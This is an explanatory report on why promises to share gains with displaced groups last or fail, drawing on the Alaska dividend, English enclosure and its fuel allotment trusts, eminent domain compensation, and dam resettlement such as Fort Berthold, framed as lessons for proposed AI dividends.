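# Promises to share gains with displaced groups: why some lasted, and what that means for AI dividends

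## What these promises are and how to tell whether one was kept

A benefit-sharing promise is a commitment to give a group of people part of the gains from a change that also causes them a loss. Governments have made such promises when taking land for dams or settlement, mining companies to communities around a mine, and employers to workers whose jobs were about to be mechanized. Since 2019, AI developers and politicians have made or proposed similar promises about the profits of AI. Payments under some of the older promises continued for generations. Under others, they stopped within a few years or shrank while the promise stayed in force.

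Alaska has kept its oil fund and its dividend formula, but it now pays residents much less than the formula requires. The state saves part of its oil income in the Alaska Permanent Fund and has paid residents a yearly dividend from it since 1982. The fund stood at $91.9 billion in 2026 (Alaska News, *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state*, 2026). The formula remains in state law, though lawmakers have set the amount themselves since 2016 (Chilkat Valley News). In 2026 the formula called for roughly $3,800 per resident (Smith, *Alaska House passes draft operating budget with a $1,500 PFD*, 2026). Residents got $1,000, about a quarter of that, plus a separate $200 for energy costs (Office of the Alaska Governor, *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief*, 2026). Whether the state kept its promise depends on what exactly it promised and on what one measures.

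### The parts of a promise

Every benefit-sharing promise has seven parts, even if its drafter didn't write them all down. In an invented example, a company wants to dig a mine in a valley where 200 families farm, and promises them a share of the mine's earnings. The families are the displaced group, meaning people who lose land, access to resources, or work because of the change that produces the gains.

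| Part | What it settles | In the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Promisor | Who makes the promise and must pay | The mining company |
| Beneficiaries | Who may claim payment | The 200 families and their heirs |
| Base | The quantity from which the share is calculated | The value of the ore sold |
| Trigger | The condition that makes a payment, or an increase, fall due | The first sale of ore |
| Payment | How much, in what form and how often | 5% of the base, in cash, every year |
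| Holder of the money | Who keeps the money until the beneficiaries receive it | Trustees whom the families choose |
| Means of enforcement | What the beneficiaries can do if payment stops | Sue the company or reclaim the land |

A small change in one part of a promise can undo the rest. Suppose the contract gives the families 5 percent, and the mine sells ore for 1,000 in a year and spends 900 on digging it. The families get 50 if their share is based on sales, but only 5 if it is based on profit. If it is based on profit and the company also pays its parent firm a management fee of 100, no profit is left and the families get nothing.

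The trigger for payment deserves the same suspicion. An outsider can check whether the first ore has been sold, but a promise to pay "when the mine can afford it" gives the company discretion, the freedom to decide whether, when or how much to pay. Who holds the money also affects how easily the company can avoid paying. If the money sits in the company's own account, the company has to part with it again for each year's payment, whereas if trustees hold it, the company would have to act, probably publicly, to get it back.

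### Why a promisor stops paying

Suppose the valley is worth 100 units of money to the families, and the company offers them a single payment of 150 once the mine is running. The mine will bring the company 400, before subtracting that payment. When they sign, the families expect to end up 50 better off and the company expects to end up 250 better off.

The families then hand over the land. When the payment falls due, the company has its mine whether it pays or not, so it compares the 150 it owes with what refusing would cost it. The families and others might win court damages, block a road, or hurt the company's reputation in the next valley where it wants to dig. If those losses add up to 200, the company pays. If they add up to 60, it saves 90 by refusing, and the families have given up 100 for nothing. This is called the commitment problem, in which the promisor loses its reason to pay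 once it has received what it wanted.

The families may expect this. If they put the chance of payment at *p*, the promise is worth 150 × *p* to them, and they should accept only if *p* is above two thirds. If *p* is lower, a deal that would have left both sides better off does not happen. This assumes the families can refuse, which they can't if the promisor is able to take the land anyway.

Outright refusal is not even the company's best move. With refusal costing 60, it can offer the families a "revised" payment of 50. That leaves the company 10 better off than refusing, and the families, who would otherwise get nothing, have some reason to sign. The agreement survives, and the families have exchanged land worth 100 for 50. Their promise is now hollow, meaning that it is still in force on paper but pays little of what its terms called for. (A promise is also hollow if the money never reaches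 the people who lost.)

A drafter can change this arithmetic by increasing what the promisor would lose by refusing to pay, for instance with a clause that returns the land if payment stops. The drafter can also reduce the sum still owed when the promisor's incentive changes. If the company pays 100 at the handover and owes only 50 later, the prospect of losing 60 by refusing is enough to make it pay the 50. That loss may shrink with the debt, though, because courts often award damages in proportion to the debt and people may protest less over 50 than over 150.

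None of this requires bad faith, because the person who decides whether to pay is often a successor who never made the promise and has other bills to meet. In April 2026, the public radio station KYUK reported in *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* that a dividend of about $3,800 would have required nearly half of the state's $3 billion rainy-day fund and a three-quarters vote in both chambers. A legislator can sincerely believe in the dividend and still be unwilling to spend that much of the fund on it.

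### The obsolescing bargain

Raymond Vernon, who coordinated a large Harvard study of multinational companies, described a closely related pattern, the obsolescing bargain, in his book *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) explain in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* that a foreign company has more bargaining power at first because it could invest in several countries, so a government offers it generous terms. Once the company has built its mine or drilled its wells, it cannot move them, and the government can raise taxes or take over the whole operation. The government has more reason to do so if profits turn out larger than expected or if local firms have learned to do the work. Scholars first used the model to explain the wave of nationalizations in the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took over foreign-owned mines and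 oil fields.

In Vernon's cases, power moved from the company to the government. In a benefit-sharing promise, it moves from the displaced group to the promisor because the group, like Vernon's company, has already delivered something it cannot take back. The promisor may be a company or a government, since the shift depends on who has already performed and who still has to. Lenders can also end up on the weak side. Gould and Winters (2007), in *An Obsolescing Bargain in Chad*, use the model to explain why the World Bank had to renegotiate its bargain with Chad over the Chad–Cameroon oil pipeline, which the Bank had helped to finance.

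Eden and colleagues concede that by 2004 most scholars of international business thought the model had outlived its usefulness, because so many companies had kept their bargains intact. When Chile nationalized its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott recovered nearly the full value of its investment because it had built alliances inside Chile and abroad. Anaconda, another American copper company, had no allies in Chile and received no compensation at the time. Oil companies defeated Canada's National Energy Program by enlisting the US government, moving their rigs out of the country and cancelling new investments. Carmakers in Mexico grew stronger after they entered the country, because local suppliers came to depend on them and the government was waiting for more of their technology.

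Displaced groups could certainly copy the alliances, since a village can find lawyers, churches, unions or a foreign newspaper to support it. But a farmer whose valley is under water cannot move the farm to another country, as the oil companies moved their rigs, and usually has no further investment to withhold. Eden's *The realist adjusts the sails* (2000), a review of Vernon's books, describes governments asking a company that has settled in, "What have you done for me lately?" Manufacturers could answer with new products and technology, but most displaced groups gave everything they had to give at the start.

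Some exceptions matter for drafting. A mining company also invests capital in the valley that it can't easily move, and if its trucks need a road across the families' remaining land, or its mine needs their labor, the families keep leverage over it. Workers who must operate the old equipment until the new equipment is ready have similar leverage until the changeover ends. The main question about any promise is therefore what the promisor will still need from the group in the year the payment falls due.

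### Four measures of durability

A promise is durable if it still pays roughly what its terms called for, in real value, after those in power have changed. Judging whether a promise was durable and whether the money went to the right people takes four measurements.

The simplest measure is the payment divided by the amount the terms required. For Alaska in 2026, that is $1,000 out of $3,800, or 26%. The Alaska Legislative Finance Division's *Transaction Change Detail* (2026) lists $674.1 million for the dividend against the $2,365.9 million the governor had requested, which gives 28%. Counting the $200 for energy costs would raise the first figure to 32%, but it is better left out because neither the formula nor any other promise required it. The measure is useless where the terms let the promisor choose the amount, since a company that promised "up to 5%" has met its obligation even if it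 paid nothing.

Measuring real value over time shows whether inflation has eroded the payment. A fixed yearly sum loses half its purchasing power in about 24 years if prices rise by 3% a year, and after a century it buys about 5% of what it once did. This happens even if the promisor pays every cent on time and so scores 100% on the first measure. The comparison needs a starting point, normally the first full payment, and a price index that suits the beneficiaries. In Alaska the two measures happen to agree. Alaska Beacon (2025) described the $1,000 dividend then under discussion as an inflation-adjusted low, and the same $1,000 bought less a year later.

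Another measure is how many changes of government or management the promise survived. Years alone can mislead, because a promise that lasts twenty years under one ruler has not faced a real test. A change counts only if it brings in people who had no part in making the promise and who have the power to stop paying. Even a long run can end. Jay Hammond, the governor behind Alaska's fund, expected that residents who received a dividend would stop later politicians from tampering with it. *The Latest Oil-to-Cash Battleground* (2016), a post from the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, noted that this prediction had held for 34 years, but the post was prompted by a new governor's decision to cut the dividend by about half. Anyone grading the promise in 2015 would have called it durable, so a grade should always include its date.

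Research on multinational companies supports judging a promise over its whole life. Eden and colleagues describe a study by Vachani of how foreign companies fared with the Indian government between 1973 and 1985. Vachani separated success in any one negotiation from the trend over several, because different factors might drive each. Similarly, good terms at the signing, or one good year, are weak evidence of how a promise will fare in its tenth year.

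The last measure is whether the payments went to the people who lost. It consists of the share of those people who received anything and the share of the money that went to them. If the mining company pays its 150 in equal parts to all 20,000 households in the district, all 200 valley families receive something, but together they receive only 1.5. If it pays only the 150 families who were still in the valley when the clerk drew up the list, all the money goes to people who lost, but a quarter of those who lost get nothing. Alaska's dividend goes to residents in general rather than to a displaced group, so it is good evidence about whether payments last but poor evidence about whether they reach the people who lost.

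The four results should stay separate, because in an average, a generous payment to the wrong households could offset paying nothing to the intended ones.

### What the surviving records leave out

Promises that last leave more records than promises that fail. A fund that still operates has annual reports, budget lines, lawsuits and press coverage. A spoken assurance to farmers who then scattered to three cities may have left no record. Suppose governments and companies made 100 promises and 20 lasted. If all 20 left good records but only a quarter of the 80 failures did, a historian will find 40 promises and conclude that half lasted, when only one in five did.

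The recorded failures are not typical either. Many were recorded because somebody sued, and people who can sue have lawyers, documents and some standing before a court. Failed promises that were informal or made to weaker groups are therefore the most likely to be missing. Informal promises can look safer than they were, because people retell the ones that lasted for generations and easily forget the ones that failed.

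Differences in strength between groups also make it hard to tell whether the form of a promise helps it last. A group with allies, money or control of something the promisor needs is likely to win better terms at the start and, for the same reasons, better compliance afterwards. Kennecott's alliances protected it in 1971, and a company with such alliances could presumably also negotiate a good contract. If strong groups tend to get trust funds and weak groups tend to get vague letters, trust funds will appear to work even if they have no effect.

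Some comparisons are less exposed to this problem. When a single treaty or statute covers both strong and weak groups, differences in what they received cannot come from the wording. When one group's terms change while its strength stays about the same, a change in payment is better evidence of what the terms did. Clean cases of either kind are rare, and most of the historical cases are single promises, each with a different group and promisor. For those, the best available evidence is usually what stood in the promisor's way when it tried to pay less, and whether that was a clause in the agreement or the group itself.

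## Deciding who is owed: the enclosure of English common land

Anyone drafting a promise to share gains has to decide who is owed before deciding how much. If the list of beneficiaries leaves people out, as when the clerk in the valley missed a quarter of the families, even a century of on-time payments will not reach them. Between about 1750 and 1850, officials in England drew up thousands of such lists under acts of Parliament that allowed landowners to enclose a parish, meaning a village and the land around it. Enclosure ended the villagers' shared use of land and divided it into private plots. People who could prove a right over the shared land were to receive plots in return.

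Each of these acts was therefore a benefit-sharing promise, but an unusual one because it compensated people once, in land. This left the promisor little chance to break the promise later. Many of the people who got nothing had never been counted among those who were owed something.

### Legal rights and customary uses

*The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2024) describes the system that enclosure replaced at Barton-upon-Humber, Lincolnshire. Farmers there owned strips scattered through three large open fields. River meadows, a marsh, pastures for cows and horses, and open upland surrounded the fields. In parishes like this, villagers could graze animals on the stubble after the harvest, cut turf, bracken and gorse, and dig clay, sand and stone for building. Poorer families, mostly the women and children, also gleaned, collecting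 the grain that harvesters had left on the ground.

Two women cutting gorse side by side could have different claims in law. One might own a cottage that carried a right of common, which she could prove with a deed or the records of the manor court. The other might cut gorse because her family had always done so. In Gateward's Case (1607), the judges held that people could not claim a right of common merely because they lived in a place, partly because the inhabitants were a changing group with no lasting interest in the land. In Steel v Houghton (1788), the Court of Common Pleas held that nobody had a general right to glean, or gather the grain left after harvest. Villages often let people use the common and glean anyway, so a family could depend on both for generations without owning anything that an enclosure had to replace.

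A laborer who rented the cottage was hardly better off. The right belonged to the property, so the landlord received the compensation, even if the tenant owned the cow.

### The steps of an enclosure

An enclosure began with a petition from landowners. Their lawyer drafted a bill, they discussed it at a public meeting, and they posted a notice on the church door for three summer Sundays. With the petition they sent Parliament a list of all the landowners in the parish, showing the value of each one's land and whether they had signed as for, against or neutral. Villagers who used the common but owned no land were not on this list and had no say.

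Small owners had a say in proportion to their land. Parliament set no threshold until 1836. Before then, people understood that the owners of three quarters or four fifths of the land by value had to agree, though some enclosures went ahead with less support. Three families who owned 80% of the land by value could therefore overrule fifty families who owned the rest.

A committee of members of Parliament checked the bill against the procedural rules. If it became law, commissioners, usually three, carried it out. The landowners had already named them in the bill. The commissioners held meetings where people claimed their rights. Each claimant had to prove a right, and long habit was not enough, so people who used the land only by custom were excluded at this stage. Some people with good claims could also lose them by being late. At Sonning in Berkshire, a notice of November 14, 1816 gave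 owners until December 4 to submit any outstanding claims, after which they would get no land.

The commissioners then issued the award, the document that assigned every plot. This took about three years at Kingston Deverill in Wiltshire, and eight years from the act at Trumpington, near Cambridge. Trumpington Local History Group's *The Trumpington Inclosure Act and Award* notes that most of the changes on the ground there followed the harvest of 1802, seven years before the award. Claimants could appeal to the local magistrates or to the Court of Chancery, but an appeal was of little use to someone with no legal right to base it on.

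The historian E. P. Thompson called enclosure "a plain enough case of class robbery", carried out under rules that property owners had written. Heldring and colleagues report that scholars now agree there was little corruption, and that many praise the commissioners for their care. Both descriptions can be true, because even an honest commissioner who applied the rules to every claim had no power to compensate a family the rules left out.

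### What a plot cost

Villagers who did receive land had to share the cost of the enclosure, including the lawyer, the survey, the commissioners, new roads and fences. Heldring and colleagues cite an estimate of at least £12 an acre. At that rate, an owner of 20 acres would have owed at least £240, almost five times the yearly income of a farm that size. Payment was due at the time of the enclosure, before better harvests could help cover it.

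At Barton, three families owned 63% of the parish after the enclosure award. One of them, the Upplebys, had owned the tithes, a right to about a tenth of what the parish's farmers produced, and the award set aside land to replace them. A household that cut its fuel on the marsh had also taken a little of the parish's produce each year, but it got nothing for giving that up unless it could prove a right to it.

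Suppose one of the smaller owners at Barton had 20 acres, could not borrow, and could sell enclosed land for £30 an acre. To raise £240, he would have to sell 8 acres, leaving him 12 acres in a single block in place of 20 acres of scattered strips and the use of the common. Even if each acre then yielded 45% more, the highest estimate Heldring and colleagues give for wheat, his 12 acres would produce only as much as 17.4 acres had before. A neighbor who could pay from savings would keep all his land and the whole increase.

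Fencing was harder still on the smallest owners. Where each owner had to fence his own plot, the cost per acre rose as the plot shrank. A cottager with a square one-acre plot needed 278 yards of fence, while a farmer with a square 100-acre plot needed about 2,780 yards, a tenth as much per acre.

### How much the poor lost

Arthur Young, the best-known farming writer of the period, had promoted enclosure for decades when he set out in 1800 to learn how it had affected the poor. In *An Inquiry into the Propriety of Applying Wastes to the Better Maintenance and Support of the Poor* (1801), he concluded that nineteen enclosure acts in twenty had harmed them. The ratio is an informed opinion more than a measurement, because Young relied on local accounts from parishes that were not a random sample, and bread was exceptionally expensive at the time. It still deserves some weight because it went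 against a policy he had long promoted. He continued to believe in the gains from enclosure, and argued in 1808 that it raised wheat yields by about half.

Young's report of 1808 also records the regrets of a commissioner named Forster, who had worked on twenty enclosures and believed they had harmed some 2,000 poor people. Forster explained that many villagers who grazed animals on the common could not prove a right to do so. Most of those who received land got an acre or less, too little to feed a cow, and they usually sold the cow and the land to richer farmers.

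Historians still disagree about how many laborers had much to lose. J. M. Neeson's *Commoners* (1993), which draws heavily on records from Northamptonshire, argues that common rights helped many villagers avoid living on wages alone, and that even people without land gathered fuel and food. *Enclosures, Common Rights, and Women* (1990), by the economic historian Jane Humphries, tries to put a value on these uses. Humphries used market prices where people bought and sold common rights or the products of the common, and the price of something similar where they didn't. This method estimates what access was worth to a family that had it, but not how many families had it. Because women and children did most of the work on the commons, Humphries concludes that enclosure weakened their position in the family and made whole households more dependent on wages.

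Leigh Shaw-Taylor's *Parliamentary Enclosure and the Emergence of an English Agricultural Proletariat* (2002) uses records from ten settlements in the south and east Midlands to count the laborers who held common rights. Most had none before enclosure, so losing those rights cannot have made them dependent on wages. This is strong evidence against the old view that every cottager kept a cow. However, the findings may not apply to heaths and fens, where commons were larger, and a count of rights leaves out families who collected firewood without holding one. Anyone drawing up a modern list of who is owed must also choose whether to count only people with legal rights, who could sue, or all users, which is the only way to find out who will be poorer.

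Even villagers whom the commissioners compensated could end up worse off. Elaine Tan, in *Bull is Half the Herd*, points out that getting a cow in calf was cheap in open-field villages. After enclosure, someone with one or two cows could not afford to keep a bull and had trouble hiring one. Tan calculates how much land a cow-keeper would have needed to be as well off as before, and finds that even commoners who received some land lost out. The land gave them grazing, but they no longer had cheap use of a bull. Earlier research described by the Cato Institute (2023) found that the number of small landowners in Northamptonshire fell by 21% in parishes after enclosure and did not change in parishes that stayed open.

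The gains from enclosure were real, though their size is uncertain. Parishes that chose enclosure differed from those that didn't, so simply comparing their harvests would be misleading. Heldring and colleagues addressed this using data on 3,641 parishes, 1,163 of which had enclosed by act of Parliament. Local members sat on the committees that checked the bills, so petitions from some areas were more likely to succeed. The researchers predicted whether each parish would enclose from the share of petitions that had succeeded in nearby parishes with similar representatives. These predictions had little to do with the parish's own soil or farmers.

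They estimate that enclosure raised wheat yields by 45% and made land much more unequal. The Gini coefficient for the value of plots, which is 0 when all plots are worth the same and approaches 100 when a few hold nearly all the value, rose by 22 points against a mean of 74. The 45% applies to parishes whose decision to enclose depended on their chance of success in Parliament. Across all parishes, including those that had already enclosed much of their land privately, their estimate of the average gain is 75 to 78% lower, or about 10 to 11%. Older studies' estimates range from almost no gain to about 25%. The inequality figure covers only plots, so it excludes families that had no land before or after enclosure.

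### Land in trust for fuel

In some parishes, the landowners set aside a plot for the poor as a group, so nobody had to prove an individual right. Trustees held the land and either let villagers cut fuel there or rented it out and bought fuel with the income. Victoria County History's *Stanwell* (1962) records 30 acres at Stanwell, west of London, held in trust for occupiers of houses worth under £5 a year who had received no allotment under the award.

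A few miles away, Hampton's common was a stretch of gorse, briers and heather where villagers grazed cattle and cut brushwood to burn, according to Twickenham Museum's *Hampton Hill*. Parliament passed the enclosure act in 1811, and The National Archives dates the award to June 2, 1826. Local property holders got most of the common. The trustees got 10.14 acres to supply fuel to the parish's poor, according to Hampton Fund's *Annual Report for the year ended 30 June 2023* (2023). They later rented the land out to plant nurseries, and in 1988 they sold it for development. A representative of the charity told Teddington Nub News in *Up Close with The Hampton Fund and One Richmond* that the buyer was the supermarket chain Sainsbury's.

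The trustees invested the money, and the charity still pays for fuel. Hampton Fund's *Annual Report for the year ended 30 June 2024* (2024) records 2,121 fuel grants worth £1.14 million, or about £539 each, most of them paid directly to energy suppliers. The charity gave another £1.43 million to local organizations and had net assets of £64.4 million.

Even this fund has trouble keeping up with inflation. Open Charities' *Hampton Fuel Allotment* lists its assets as £62.8 million in June 2021 and £63.2 million in June 2025. British consumer prices rose by roughly a quarter over those four years, so the fund lost about a fifth of its real value. The trustees knowingly accepted part of that risk. In 2022–23 they added only 2% to the permanent endowment, well below inflation, because matching inflation would have left less for people struggling with their energy bills that winter.

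### Why the trustees' land kept its value

A cottager's acre in Hampton and an acre of the fuel allotment both became far more valuable as London grew. If the cottager sold in 1826 to pay for a fence, the later increase in value went to the buyer and the buyer's heirs. The trustees still owned their land 162 years later, when a supermarket wanted to buy it. They had no household debts that could force a sale, and the land was not divided among heirs when a trustee died.

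It also helped that the land, kept as one piece, was large enough to attract a commercial tenant. If the commissioners had divided the 10.14 acres among 100 poor households, each would have had about 490 square yards, enough for a vegetable garden but not for a cow.

When trustees did sell, they had to use the money for the charity's purposes, whereas a cottager who sold an acre could spend the proceeds on anything, including debts. Parliament set a stricter rule for field gardens, similar land that some enclosures provided for laborers to cultivate. Under the Commons Act 1876, the wardens of field gardens could sell them and buy other land nearby, but they had to hold the new land for the same purpose, as the court explained in *Snelling Merison v Burstow Parish Council* (2013).

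Charity trustees must also try to get a good price, which can put the beneficiaries' interests in conflict with the neighbors'. In Hansard's *HL Deb 26 June 1989 vol 509 c572WA* (1989), the retired judge Lord Denning asked whether the Charity Commission, the regulator, was telling trustees to favor a developer's bid even when local people opposed it. The government denied that the Commission's report implied this.

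Having trustees was not enough to protect a charity's income, as Sunbury, the parish next to Hampton, shows. Victoria County History's *Sunbury* (1962) records that the commissioners allotted some 63 acres there to buy fuel for the poor, six times as much as at Hampton. The charity sold the land in stages between about 1895 and 1926 and put the proceeds into stock that brought in £115 in 1950. The law then limited most trustees to safe securities with a fixed income, which steadily lost value to inflation. The Charity Commission's *Sunbury Fuel Allotment* lists an income of £3,037 for the year to March 2025. That is £48 for each acre the charity once held, compared with roughly £118,000 an acre at Hampton. The Hampton trustees sold when building land was expensive, and by then they could invest the money in shares.

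Sunbury's poor had fared worse under an older bargain. In 1632 Sir Robert Killigrew gave the parish £30 for them in return for permission to enclose part of the common. By 1696 nobody had received interest on the money for twenty years. Killigrew had his land from the start, while the poor depended on somebody continuing to pay the interest.

Hampton is also unusually rich among the fuel allotments that still operate. Sunninghill in Berkshire had an income of £385,628 in the year to March 2025, according to the Charity Commission's *Fuel Allotment*, while Hampton Poyle in Oxfordshire had £247, according to the Charity Commission's *Hampton Poyle Fuel Allotment Charity*. Holding land in trust gave the poor a chance to share in its later value, but how much they got depended on where the land lay and when the trustees sold it.

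### Whether the recipients are the heirs

Any of today's recipients in Hampton who descend from the people who lost out when the common was enclosed do so by coincidence. The Charity Commission's *Governing document Hampton Fuel Allotment* directs the trustees to help residents of the ancient town of Hampton who are in need or ill. Fuel grants now also go to households on low incomes in Teddington, Twickenham and Whitton. Applicants don't have to show that an ancestor cut brushwood on the common.

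In the 1820s the people the trust helped were probably much closer to the people who had lost out, because the parish's poor must have included many of the families who had burned that brushwood. A small owner who had sold a plot to pay for its fence may not have counted as poor, and so could have lost land without gaining fuel. As people moved in and out of the area, the two groups overlapped even less, although the trust still followed its terms.

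A tighter definition would have caused other problems. Stanwell's rule fitted the losers well at first, but inflation has pushed every ordinary rent in England above £5 a year, so the rule would now exclude everyone. A rule based on descent would keep its meaning but become very hard to run. If a villager of 1826 had two children, and each descendant also had two, the seventh generation alone would have 128 members, most of them living somewhere else.

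"Inhabitants in need" is a class that can last indefinitely, but it is also the kind of changing group to which the judges in Gateward's Case had refused a right of common. A charity avoids that difficulty because the trustees own the property, and a resident only has to qualify when applying. In exchange, the residents gave up control, since they can apply for a grant but have no right to one, and they choose none of the trustees. The vicar of St Mary's serves automatically, the borough council and local churches nominate six others, and the trustees can co-opt up to five more.

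A drafter who wants money to reach the people who lost out must therefore identify them at the start, counting those who used the resource as well as those who held legal title to it, and pay them while they can still be found. Land or capital held in trust for a place can supplement those payments, but its benefits will gradually pass to whoever lives there.

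## Paying once or continuing to pay: land taken for cities and dams

Once a drafter has decided who is owed, they have to choose between a single payment and continuing payments. A later government or manager can't cancel a single payment that has already been made, but the recipients usually gain nothing more if the project does better than expected. A continuing share can grow with the project, but it can also stop. Governments that take land for roads, housing and dams have mostly paid once.

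### What the market-value rule leaves out

Eminent domain, which the British call compulsory purchase, is a government's power to buy property from an owner who does not want to sell. In the United States, an agency first makes an offer. If the owner refuses, the agency can ask a court to order the sale and set the price. The Constitution requires "just compensation", which the Supreme Court has defined as the property's fair market value (Lee 2013, *Just Undercompensation*).

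The rule stops owners from holding out. Without it, if a city needed 100 adjoining lots and had bought 99, the last owner could demand most of the value of the whole project. But the rule pays market value, which reflects what willing sellers will accept, and most of the 100 owners had not chosen to sell.

An owner who would not leave her home for less than $130,000 gets $100,000 if similar houses sell for that. The city pays a grocer for the shop, but usually not for the customers lost when it moves. A tenant has little or nothing that the city must buy, so the money goes to the landlord, as it did under enclosure. Neighbors who lent each other money and looked after each other's children are separated, and the city doesn't pay them for losing that help because it wasn't property that anyone owned.

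Market value compensates former owners for all or most of their loss, but it gives them no share of any later rise in value. Courts value the land on the date of the taking and ignore the project's own effect on prices, according to a legal digest from the National Academies Press. If a new station triples the price of the land around it, the people who gave up the site get none of the increase.

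The Supreme Court has acknowledged the shortfall and called it "part of the burden of common citizenship". *Fairness and Equity or Judicial Bait and Switch*, a law review article, quotes the objection that this is a conclusion, not a reason. A better defense is that courts can't measure attachment to a home, since every owner would claim a strong one. But a legislature could add a fixed percentage to every award. Since 2006, Michigan has required payment of at least 125% of market value for people's main homes.

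### Who received market value in Chicago

Courts and agencies don't always pay market value either. Munch (1976), in *An Economic Analysis of Eminent Domain*, studied land that Chicago bought for three urban renewal projects between 1962 and 1970. Munch used ordinary property sales in similar areas to work out how prices depended on tax assessments and other features, then used the results to estimate the market value of each of 773 properties the city had bought.

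When one property was worth 10% more than another, the city paid between 13% and 23% more for it, depending on the zoning class. If the city had paid market value, the difference would have been about 10%. As a rough guide, the owner of a $7,000 property got about $5,000, the owner of a $13,000 property got roughly its value, and the owner of a $40,000 property might get two or three times its value.

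Munch's explanation is the cost of going to court. A lawyer must spend a minimum number of hours on any case, however small. Suppose a court fight costs at least $1,500 and raises the award by 15%. The owner of a $7,000 building would lose money by fighting, because the award would rise by only $1,050, while the award for a $40,000 building would rise by $6,000. The city could spread its costs by handling several similar properties in one case. But it had to use its own legal department for every case, so an owner with enough at stake could hire a better lawyer.

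The market values are estimates, and in one zoning class they explained only about 15% of the variation in what the city paid. The highest estimated value was $38,600, so the figure for a $40,000 property is a slight extrapolation. Still, the pattern appeared in all four zoning classes.

Later evidence from New York City also shows payments that differed from market value. *An Empirical Study of Compensation Paid in Eminent Domain Settlements* (Chang, 2010) used some 80,000 sales to value 430 properties whose owners had settled with the city between 1990 and 2002, and found that more than half of the owners received less than market value. For owners who went to court, *An Empirical Study of Court‐Adjudicated Takings Compensation in New York City* (Chang, 2011) found that judges usually sided with the government. Some of those rulings may have been right, because every owner of the 27 properties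 valued in that study had claimed more than market value.

A promise of "fair value, to be settled in court" is therefore likely to favor people who can afford a lawyer. Publishing a schedule of payments would help those who can't, as would requiring the promisor to pay their legal costs.

### What Congress added in 1970

Downs (1970), in *Uncompensated Nonconstruction Costs Which Urban Highways and Urban Renewal Impose*, examined the losses that highway and renewal projects caused households and the government did not compensate. Congress passed the Uniform Relocation Assistance and Real Property Acquisition Policies Act at the end of that year. For projects that use federal money, the act provides moving expenses to tenants and businesses as well as owners. Homeowners could also get up to $15,000 toward a comparable home, and tenants up to $4,000 toward rent or a down payment. Congress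 left those limits unchanged until 1987, by which time prices had nearly tripled.

The act counted people who used a building as well as those who owned it, unlike the English enclosure commissioners. Garnett, a law professor, argues that scholars have exaggerated how badly owners fare because they look only at what the Constitution requires and overlook relocation payments. Garnett also describes evidence that planners rerouted Chicago's freeways in the 1950s to avoid Catholic churches. Parishes with enough influence to get a road moved did not need compensation. The act still pays nothing for a lost community or for later gains.

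### What happened to people moved by dams

A large dam can displace a whole valley at once, including its employers, shops and common pastures. *The Risks and Reconstruction Model for Resettling Displaced Populations* (1997), by World Bank sociologist Michael Cernea, identifies eight ways displacement makes people poorer. Paying owners the market value of their land and houses does little about most of these.

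| Cernea's risk | What a market-value payment does about it |
|---|---|
| Landlessness | Helps owners, if similar land is for sale at that price |
| Joblessness | Nothing for laborers who worked on other people's land |
| Homelessness | Helps owners, though the price of an old hut may not buy a new one |
| Marginalization, or loss of economic and social standing | Nothing directly |
| Food insecurity | Helps until the cash runs out |
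| More illness and death | Nothing directly |
| Loss of access to common land, forest and water | Nothing, unless the group held title |
| Breakup of the community | Nothing |

Even the first risk is harder to avoid than it looks. If 5,000 families receive cash in the same month and all look for farms nearby, they will push up the price of land, and an award that matched the earlier market price won't buy a replacement.

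Thayer Scudder, an anthropologist, compared resettlement at 50 dams in *The Future of Large Dams* (2005). At 36 of the 44 dams with enough information (82%), most of the displaced people ended up with lower living standards. Most recovered their old standard at 5 dams (11%) and improved on it at 3 (7%). Scudder had begun this work in 1956 among 57,000 Tonga people forced to leave the Gwembe Valley, and for most of his career he hoped that well-run dams would do more good than harm. Leslie (2014) reported in the New York Times that by the age of 84 Scudder had concluded that large dams were not worth their cost.

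The 50 dams were not a random sample, and researchers may be more likely to study resettlements that go badly. *Resettlement from large dams*, a review by the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED), also found that the great majority of publications described bad or inadequate outcomes. It found no confirmation in scientific journals that outcomes had improved, although the World Bank and other lenders had kept strengthening their rules. Scudder's results show that the usual package of cash, land and houses rarely restored what people had, but not whether a continuing payment would have done better, because the dams differed in many other ways.

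### The Garrison Dam at Fort Berthold

At Fort Berthold in North Dakota, Congress paid once and then agreed to pay again 43 years later. The reservation is home to the Mandan, Hidatsa and Arikara, known together as the Three Affiliated Tribes. The Garrison Dam flooded 152,360 acres of it, including all of its irrigable land, according to *Indian Issues* (2007), testimony by Congress's audit office, the GAO. The Interior Department estimated that 289 families, 78% of those on the reservation, lived in the area to be flooded. The Army Corps of Engineers altered the project to protect the town of Williston but did nothing to protect the tribes (Prairie Public's *Bottomlands Relocation* (2021)).

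Congress had no comparable land sales to go by, so it built up a price item by item. GAO's *Indian Issues* (1991) lists $5.1 million for land, buildings, and moving people and cemeteries, and $7.5 million for everything else, including spiritual ties to the land. In 1949 the tribes had valued their land at about $22 million, $9.4 million more than the $12.6 million total. They accepted the lower sum partly because they feared getting even less if they held out. The Corps had also been building the dam since 1946, so the tribes were bargaining over land that the government was already preparing to flood.

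Congress considered giving the tribes a continuing benefit. *Fort Berthold Reservation, N. Dak*, a House committee report, contains a version of the bill that reserved 20,000 kilowatts of the dam's power for the tribes to sell and distribute on what was left of the reservation. At a 2001 hearing on the reservation, the tribal chairman, Tex Hall, listed access to the dam's electricity among the Corps's unkept promises, along with a new hospital and adequate roads (Senate Committee on Indian Affairs' *Equitable Compensation Act* (2001)).

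In 1986 a committee appointed by the Interior Secretary recommended paying the Fort Berthold tribes between $178.4 million and $411.8 million more. GAO objected that the tribes' consultant had overstated their losses, for instance by assuming that families on the reservation had earned the national median income. GAO instead adjusted the $9.4 million gap to 1990 values. Using the inflation rate gave $51.8 million, which implies growth of about 4.4% a year. Using the interest rate on corporate bonds gave $149.2 million, nearly three times as much, which implies about 7.2% a year.

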